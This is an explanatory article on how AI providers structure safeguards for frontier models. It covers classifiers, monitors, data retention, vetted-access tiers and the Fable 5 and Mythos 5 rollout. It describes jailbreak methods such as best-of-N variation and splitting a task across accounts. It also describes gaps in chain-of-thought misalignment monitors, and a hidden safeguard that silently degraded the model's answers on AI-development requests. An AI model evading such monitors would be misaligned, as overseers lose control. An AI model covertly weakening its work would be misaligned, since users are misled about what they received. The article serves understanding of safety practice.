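# How AI providers build, announce and justify safety systems for their most capable models

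## What a safety system contains besides the model

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. A customer sends text, called a prompt, and gets text back, or lets the model work as an agent that runs programs and edits files. The provider builds a safety system around the model to prevent, detect and respond to misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model itself. Each measure in this system is called a safeguard. Safeguards include identity checks, automated filters on prompts and answers, monitoring of stored traffic, and staff who can close an account.

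In 2026 these measures became the subject of a commercial dispute over which parts of a safety system need stored data. In June Anthropic began to keep prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had until then ruled out storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months later. By then OpenAI had announced a way to monitor customers without keeping their text.

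### One request, from login to appeal

Suppose a security engineer at a bank asks a model to search the bank's payment software for flaws and write a working exploit for one of them, to confirm that the flaw is real. The request is legitimate, but a thief could send one with the same wording. The path below combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices because the two companies use similar layers but arrange them differently.

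The first component is a check on the account. The provider knows which organisation is paying from the login, or from the secret key that the bank's software sends with each request. It may also know whether a customer has been approved for security work. OpenAI runs a trusted-access programme in which organisations apply for their teams and individuals verify their identity, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help collection lists a Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the model completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit under its standard safeguards, and 92% under the looser setting for verified defenders. But an account check cannot establish who is using the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse through stolen enterprise credentials, which the company finds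 hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Next the provider runs classifiers, smaller automated models that score text for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each targeting a particular kind of violation. When one flags a request, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt (the text a model receives before the user's) to steer the answer instead of ending the request. OpenAI works in two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity or to biology and chemistry, then a slower reasoning model sorts the model's responses by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. The first stage would almost certainly flag the bank's request. Whether the second should let it through depends on who owns the software, and the text may not include that information.

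The model is also trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI tested these refusals with the other safeguards switched off, using a fixed set of adversarial prompts built to trick earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve still worked, which is a fair argument for having more than one layer of safeguards. When deciding whether to refuse, the model can use the whole conversation, but ordinarily not earlier conversations or those on other accounts. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a forbidden project into individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, a tactic that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

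A further check can run on the output while the model writes its answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes. If their pattern suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it or let it resume. For Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, Anthropic can use a fallback, in which a less capable model takes over the query. These checks also affect people with harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, with the largest drop for everyday questions such as what a lab result means.

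If the engineer lets the model work as an agent, a second danger is that it does something nobody asked for. To guard against this, OpenAI's misalignment monitor analyses the model's chain of thought (its written working) together with its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the work. Some requests also reach the model without an identifier that ties them to a longer conversation. For those, the monitor can raise an alert, but it cannot join the requests into one sequence or stop the task automatically. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warned that the company's checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

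All of these layers act during the request or close to it. The rest depend on logs of prompts and answers, which software later analyses in bulk. Anthropic's methods include hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and the summaries are then checked together for signs of trouble across an account. This can expose what a check on one message would miss. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look like an odd but isolated question. Later analysis may come after the damage, however, and it covers only what one provider has stored, so if an attacker spreads the work over several companies' models, each company has only part of the record.

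A flag may then lead to human review. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read conversations retained under its 30-day rule. A flag can give a small set of approved reviewers controlled access, and a log that they cannot alter records each use. A reviewer can recognise that the bank's test is legitimate. But reviewers mostly read what automated systems have flagged, so they are better placed to correct false positives than to find what the classifiers missed.

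The last component is enforcement. OpenAI can add monitoring, tighten the filters on an account, invite the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", and the coarseness matters most to businesses. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings for API customers (those whose own software calls the model) are tied to thresholds across the entire account, so a firm that serves thousands of people through one account can receive warnings because of a few of them. Both providers let such a firm attach an identifier for each end user. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also advises firms to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders and to set up an internal human review.

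Someone who loses access can appeal. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These figures don't give an error rate for all bans, because fewer than 4% of bans were appealed and the total combines policy violations with accounts opened from unsupported countries. They also don't separate businesses from individuals. A single mistake can affect many accounts. In April 2026 a company with more than 60 accounts lost access all at once, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that, after Anthropic restored the service, the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

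### Data, weights and the outside world

Providers often describe three different jobs together. For instance, the chapter on safeguards against cyber and biological harm in OpenAI's system card ends with a short passage on security controls that protect "customer data, model weights, and the infrastructure".

Protecting customer data means keeping prompts, files and answers away from people with no right to them, whether outside hackers, other customers or the provider's own employees. The provider's information security and privacy programme is responsible for this. Customer contracts also cover it, for example in clauses on how quickly the provider must report a breach.

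A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and in effect they are the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the provider's accounts, classifiers or logs. Providers protect the weights with encryption, access controls, limits on what can leave the network and programmes against insider threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. It treats weight security as separate from deployment mitigations, the measures that stop people from misusing a model in service. Eleven of the policies included weight security, and all twelve included deployment mitigations.

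The job of the safety system proper is to protect the world from the model. At Anthropic, this job belongs to a Safeguards team that combines policy, enforcement, threat intelligence and engineering. Unlike in the other two jobs, the potential adversary may be the customer, someone with the customer's password, or the model itself.

Data protection and misuse detection can conflict. A bank's privacy lawyer would like the provider to store none of the bank's traffic and be unable to read it. But to detect misuse, software under the provider's direction has to process that traffic in readable form, and to detect slow misuse, someone has to keep it for a while. Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. The lawyer can answer that a hacker could steal any stored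 prompt, or a court could demand it. Both are right, and securing the model's weights doesn't resolve the conflict, because knowing that the provider encrypts the model doesn't help the bank find out who can read its prompts.

### What the provider keeps, reads and trains on

Business customers need to ask at least three questions about their data: whether the provider stores the text, whether its staff can read it, and whether it trains models on it. They tend to ask only whether the data is private.

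According to its developer documentation, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Providers may still store data they don't train on. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a threat of harm requires it. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' verdicts on them.

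A provider can store content without letting people read it. In one arrangement, OpenAI keeps encrypted content but bars human review unless the law requires it. In another, which it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. A law firm might accept the first arrangement but reject the second.

Many regulated customers want no storage at all. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual promise that the provider will not keep covered prompts and answers after processing them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the provider as analysing the text and then discarding it. OpenAI requires customers to get approval before using ZDR and to take responsibility for making sure their own users follow the rules. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customer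 content out of the abuse logs but leaves other storage features working.

The "zero" has exceptions, which differ by provider:

- OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review, even under ZDR. Features such as file storage and batch jobs fall outside the promise, and a cache may hold encrypted intermediate data for up to 24 hours.
- Anthropic limits ZDR to certain interfaces and to its coding tool, Claude Code, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets out. If it flags a Claude Code session for a policy violation, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, a term it gives in Anthropic's *Zero data retention*.

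The safety system still runs under ZDR. Anthropic temporarily allows some customers ZDR on its strongest models, and its *Covered Models* specifies that real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all their traffic. In the bank's case, the account check, the classifiers and the model's refusals would all work as before. But the provider loses most of the record, so it can't do the later analysis across requests, and a human reviewer has much less to look at.

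Customer-managed keys address a different worry. Providers encrypt stored data, and normally hold the keys themselves. Under this arrangement the customer controls the key, and can withdraw it, after which the stored copy is unreadable. The key does not shorten the retention period. Nor does it hide anything from the provider's software while it is active, because a classifier cannot score text that it cannot decrypt. (Confidential computing, which shields data from the operator of the machine during processing, is an attempt to narrow that gap.)

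Banks, hospitals and law firms are cautious about this partly because much of the data they hold belongs to someone else, and rules or contracts restrict who may see it. A law firm has privileged communications with clients, a bank has non-public information about companies, and a drug maker has safety reports. According to Anthropic, customers said that adding a vendor that holds such data can mean notifying all of their own clients and rewriting contracts. Many also said they want anyone who reviews a flagged conversation to be one of their own employees, whom they have already trained and cleared for the material.

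Health data is one case where storage itself is not the obstacle. US law requires a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles patient records for a hospital. With that contract in place, OpenAI permits patient data on some of its interfaces under both retention arrangements described above.

### Where providers describe their systems

No single public document describes a whole safety system. A provider spreads the description over several kinds, for different readers.

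| Document | Main readers | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Buyers, journalists, the public | The new model or measure, and the reasons for it |
| Help page | Administrators, ordinary users | Rules now in force and how to change settings |
| Developer documentation | Engineers | Behaviour of each interface, with exceptions |
| Trust-centre white paper | Security and compliance teams | Architecture, threat model, access controls |
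| System card | Researchers, regulators, specialist press | Tests of the model and its safeguards |
| Risk report | Safety and policy specialists | The provider's assessment of severe risks |

The trust centre is the section of a provider's website for customers' security departments. Anthropic's help page on retention, for example, refers readers there for the threat model behind its privacy controls. Risk reports are the least familiar of the six. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage from the Fable 5 system card in which Anthropic bases its concern about speeding up AI development on its February 2026 Risk Report.

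A summary of a safety system can leave out exceptions that the provider discloses elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary for the release of GPT-6 Astra, announces misalignment monitoring on "all tool-using inference" in external use. The overview at the start of the full system card repeats the sentence. Much later in the card, OpenAI adds that it does not apply the monitor in Chat Completions, one of its interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. The exception may be harmless, but a buyer who read only the summary would not know to ask about it.

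Providers revise these texts after release, so dates matter as well. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and first corrected it two days later. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, once to spell out the limits of its alignment tests. Both companies list such changes at the front of the card. Help pages are harder to track because Anthropic's advice to API customers, for example, gives only the date of its last update.

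The fullest account of a safety system may not be public. OpenAI says the safeguards chapter of the Astra card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report and omits details that could help attackers. The internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

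## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Any customer can use Claude Fable, but Claude Mythos is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, who get looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. The company launched both as version 5 on 9 June 2026, at the same price. It kept the split for version 5.1 in September and for version 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

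The split grew out of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By June it judged that it had such safeguards, though it conceded they were stricter than it would like.

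Which safeguards are loosened in Mythos depends on the work a user is approved for. Approval for security work loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester using Mythos is still subject to the biology classifiers. The biology programme also leaves the cyber classifiers in place. In practice, the model has several safeguard settings, and all of them are called Mythos except Fable, the one for the general public.

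Because the two versions have identical weights, running the same test on both shows roughly how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its usual safeguards running. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* notes that the safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores, because weaker models finished the tasks where they intervened. Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

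### What happens when a classifier fires

Classifiers check every request to Fable and everything else the model takes in, such as files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four areas that the classifiers cover: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology, distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train another model), and a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development. Anthropic at first hid the safeguard for frontier AI development from users.

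In Anthropic's own apps, the system then reruns the blocked request on an Opus model. Opus 5 handles biology and chemistry requests, and the older Opus 4.8 handles offensive cybersecurity requests. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, but the original request remains in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation and they can edit the message.

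Developers who call Fable from their own software have to set up the hand-over themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, plus a field giving the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the status code would treat the block as an ordinary answer.

Anthropic argues for the hand-over on the grounds that an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal. The hand-over also means a classifier can reasonably be broader, since a user whose request is flagged by mistake usually still gets a somewhat weaker answer. That is true for someone asking about a virus they read about in the news, but less so for a security team, because Opus has its own cyber safeguards and may also block the request.

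### From a narrow filter to a broad one

Fable's classifiers developed from a much narrower safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so it tightened the security of the model's weights and added a filter for a small range of weapons-related conversations.

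*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu et al., 2025) describes the method behind the filter. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow or block, and had a model use it to generate a large set of example prompts and answers, including translations and disguised versions like those attackers use. They then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

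In a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the model guarded by classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is a lot given that they run on every request and catch only a few.

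The successor was mostly an attempt to reduce that overhead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that judges each answer together with its prompt, because attackers had found ways to make an answer look harmless by itself. The new system also works in two stages. A check on the model's internal activations, which takes very little computation, screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, and Anthropic put the added computation at about 1%. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, human testers found one high-risk vulnerability. It's hard to say how much stronger this system is than the first, because testing with a fixed batch of automated prompts measures something different from having people search for vulnerabilities.

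Fable 5 has a similar two-stage safeguard for cybersecurity. According to SC Media, which cites the model's system card, the first stage screens the model's activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier makes the final decision on anything flagged. Anthropic trained the new classifiers partly on attacks generated by its own automated testing systems.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to safeguards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, and to access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those safeguards. Fable's safeguards cover far more than the 2025 system did, and they usually hand a request over where that system would have stopped the answer.

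Anthropic said it stopped relying on the narrow biology filter because it worried that well-resourced groups might use its models for very risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

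A classifier can't easily distinguish legitimate biology projects from dangerous ones. Scientists making a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and a capable attacker can describe a weapons project in the same terms. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

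For cybersecurity, Anthropic used what it calls a safety margin, setting the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier model. Anthropic made the classifier even stricter three weeks after launch, after Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of the researchers' findings, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

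Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, so the reported technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but makes Fable worse for ordinary programmers because it produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

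The later changes loosened the safeguards. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. It also loosened the cyber rules with Fable 5.1.

### What Fable 5.1 answers and what it hands over

| Field | Fable 5.1 is meant to answer | Fable 5.1 hands to an Opus model |
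|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Secure code review, threat modelling, fixing known flaws, finding vulnerabilities in source code, sorting security alerts | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities |
| Biology | Lab results, symptoms, coursework, many clinical questions | Virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design, other life-science research and development |

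In the earlier example, Fable 5.1 would look for flaws in the payment software if the bank's engineer supplied the source code. If the engineer had only the compiled program, the search would go to Opus 4.8. The request for a working exploit would go to Opus 4.8 in either case.

The main change from Fable 5 is in how the safeguards treat vulnerability finding. In July Anthropic had sorted cyber work into four groups (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign). It placed vulnerability finding in two of them, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. Anthropic reasoned that Fable should be allowed to find a flaw only if those models could too, because defenders would then gain more than attackers. This distinction is difficult for a classifier to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. By September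 the company had dropped the distinction for source code, and according to the system card for Fable 5.1, finding vulnerabilities in source code is allowed at every level of access.

The published lists don't always agree. The July post lists malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign, so the classifiers aren't supposed to block them. But the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and advises professionals to apply for special access if this happens.

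### The arithmetic of rare harm

A hypothetical example shows why a provider would want to narrow what it blocks. Suppose it handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would then produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, despite the low error rate, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

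Catching more harmful requests would hardly improve this. If the classifier caught 99% of them, it would add four true flags and leave all of the false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate by 85%, to 0.015%, would remove about 8,500 false flags, and roughly one flag in 17 would then be correct.

The easiest way to get such a cut is to stop flagging whole topics where harm is very unlikely. Many people ask what a blood test means, and almost none of them are building a weapon, so not flagging these questions would remove many false flags and few, if any, true ones. Fewer people ask about virology for everyday reasons, and missing a single harmful request could matter enormously. A provider might therefore accept a hundred false flags for each true one in virology, at least if a false flag only sends the user to Opus. It could hardly do so if a person had to review every flag, because at five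 minutes each, the flags in the example would take more than 800 hours to read.

Small error rates also add up over long sessions. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.1% per request would give a session of 50 requests about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. For a coding agent that makes 1,000 requests, the chance would be 63%. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, including people who use Fable to edit letters. On its help page, Anthropic tells cybersecurity users to expect high fallback rates.

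The Fable 5.1 announcement gives two percentages, both reductions from an earlier level. For biology, Anthropic says the classifiers fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine than Fable 5's launch classifiers did. Those blocked nearly all biology, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The 85% claim is narrower than the company's August claim about biology-related fallbacks in general, and a safer guide for a buyer. A drug company shouldn't expect an 85% improvement, because its research questions still go to Opus.

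For cybersecurity, the announcement gives a figure of 60% but describes it in two ways. Near the top, it says the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Further down, it says Claude Code users should expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. The measures differ because interventions include correct ones. Part of the drop in interventions comes from the new rule on finding vulnerabilities, which allows work that the old classifier correctly blocked under the old rules. The baseline is also unclear. If "previous" means the stricter classifier of 30 June, some of the improvement only reverses the effects of that update.

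The Fable 5.1 system card provides a useful check on both figures. It says the model's cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The announcement gives no absolute false-positive rate, so customers can't work out how many requests are still wrongly flagged. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output appears, but only in biology, distillation and AI development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that point, presumably because more of those blocks are mistakes.

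### Who can get the looser safeguards

Access programmes check who is making a request and what authority they have, which the text of the request often leaves out. Anthropic's main access programme for security work is the Cyber Verification Program. It used to offer a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, which are described in the current version of its *Cyber Verification Program*.

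| Tier | Work that it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
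| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access, which the bank in the example would need for its exploit, requires much more. The bank would have to show evidence of its security programme, such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that had run for at least a year. It would also have to name its testing team, prove the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its security controls would have to include background checks and limits on outbound network traffic. If the team wanted to attack the infrastructure for transfers between banks, it would probably need Specialized Access.

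In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. By default, it requires members to accept data retention. Members may use the looser safeguards only on their own organisation's systems or for independent bug-bounty work. They need separate approval for each service they provide to clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let outside customers prompt the model.

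Customers can also benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. In August Anthropic began running it inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, and it is working with security companies to build Mythos into their tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting users steer the model. Someone who receives only a list of suggested patches can't ask the model for an exploit. This seems right, but a detailed report of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker, so the product's safety still depends on customers scanning only code they own.

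The Life Sciences Verification Program is the equivalent for biology. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Life-science professionals get Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development, and every other safeguard stays on. This is more cautious than the June plan, which was to give a small number of researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme, and organisations doing biomedical research could apply.

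The government also has a role outside biology. It approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations in June, and it works with Anthropic to review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic handles the lower cyber tiers with published criteria and target times, but gives no target time for Specialized Access.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened in February 2026, works on the same principle. Since the looser setting made such a difference in the exploit tests on GPT-6 Astra, a criminal might find it easier to pass the identity check or steal a verified account than to defeat the classifiers. That may be why Anthropic sets conditions on login security and short-lived keys even for its lowest tier.

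OpenAI is more selective in biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can be a serious obstacle for some legitimate researchers.

### Whom the vetting leaves out

Critics can object that programmes like these favour large organisations, especially American ones. The rules partly support this objection. A bank with a compliance department already has most of the documents needed for Red Team Access, while a freelance penetration tester can't apply at all, however skilled. When Fable 5.1 came out, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand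 over access, so a capable security team may be turned down because of its country's laws. Approval delays hold back defenders who follow the rules but not attackers, and a small hospital abroad may need the help more than a large American bank.

Anthropic replies that it wants to reach defenders as widely as it responsibly can. Individuals can get Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. A small testing firm without the usual accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. OpenAI made a similar case in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* when it widened its own programme in April 2026. It said it would use objective criteria such as identity checks,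 and automate them over time, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access.

These replies address an organisation's size better than its nationality. Anthropic has created an easier route for small firms, which it could do by itself. It says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad, but the June order showed that the government can immediately cut off foreign users, including those Anthropic has already approved.

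## The Fable 5 safeguard that was hidden from users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with four new classifier safeguards. Three notified users when they acted. The fourth, which covered requests about developing frontier language models, weakened Fable's answers without notice, leaving users to assume they had received the model's best answer. After heavy criticism, Anthropic stopped hiding this safeguard the next evening but kept the restriction.

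### What the safeguard did to a request

Anthropic rewrote its description of the safeguard on 11 June, so the original wording is now found mainly in other people's quotations. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted most of it from the system card. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, which feed a model text in the first stage of its training; infrastructure for training across many machines; and the design of machine-learning chips.

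Fable 5 still answered flagged requests, but Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness on them through "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. The phrase "such as" leaves it unclear which of these methods Anthropic used. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the card had ruled that out.

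The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the rest of the passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic expected little change in the model's behaviour apart from the intended one, and added that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests." Presumably this meant that Fable would stay cooperative but do the task less well. In the card's chapter on model welfare, which considers whether the model itself might have interests, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase apparent distress. Neither passage gives a figure for how much worse the answers became.

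If a university group had asked Fable why its training run kept stalling across several hundred chips, the group might have received a fluent answer that missed the cause. It could have blamed the model, its own question or the hardware, and it would have seen no notice or label indicating that a safeguard had affected the answer.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower the share, but it could still be high enough to spoil a project.

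### What Anthropic had disclosed, and where

In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". It then covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and the new rule on data retention. It said users would be told whenever one of the three classifiers sent a request to Opus 4.8. The post didn't mention the safeguard on AI development, and still didn't after the models' suspension was lifted at the end of June.

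The post also said that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. Those would have included sessions with a hidden intervention, which involved no fallback either. Including them hardly affects the average, but the claim would have misled the few users whose answers Anthropic had weakened.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card, stating plainly that it would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because critics learned about the policy from the company itself. But someone who read only the launch post would have seen a list that looked complete and a promise of notification that seemed to cover everything on it.

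### The reaction and the correction

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hold back the AI work in cancer and Alzheimer's research.

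Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised, called the concealment "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The visible version could have run for two days at most before the export controls took both models offline on 12 June.

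In the corrected system card's changelog, Anthropic recorded that it had changed the safeguard's behaviour and description. It linked to its statement but didn't mention in the changelog itself that the first version was invisible. It also left the 0.03% estimate out of the new description, and wrote only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

By autumn, developers could see much more. *Refusals and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists a refusal category called `frontier_llm`. If a developer has set up a fallback, the response names the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model handed over to another. For about an hour after a hand-over, the system may send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses still name the model but lack the marker, so software that checks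 only for the marker would miss that the fallback model had answered.

### The case for hiding it

Anthropic explained its reasoning when it withdrew the policy, in a statement that Willison reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

Mowshowitz explains that an attacker who sees a switch learns that the request crossed the line and can reword it until it gets through. To withstand this, the provider has to block many similar requests as well, including harmless ones. If the attacker can't tell which requests triggered the safeguard, the provider can target requests more precisely, and ordinary researchers are less likely to be caught. He adds that foreign rivals were the main target, and that terms of service and account bans barely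 affect them. Anthropic had already reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation, so it had some reason to expect determined opponents.

This is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic hid only one safeguard. Criminals have at least as much reason to probe the cyber classifier, and rivals trying to copy Claude have the same reason to probe the distillation classifier. Anthropic made both classifiers visible from the first day. For biology, it accepted a very broad filter because a precise one wasn't ready, and it could have done the same for AI development.

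The argument from speed also looks weaker after the reversal, since Anthropic promised a visible replacement within two days of launch. The replacement may have been cruder at first, but visibility did not make the safeguard unworkable. By September, Anthropic counted AI development among the categories with few false positives. That may partly reflect how few people send such requests, and the documentation still warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier.

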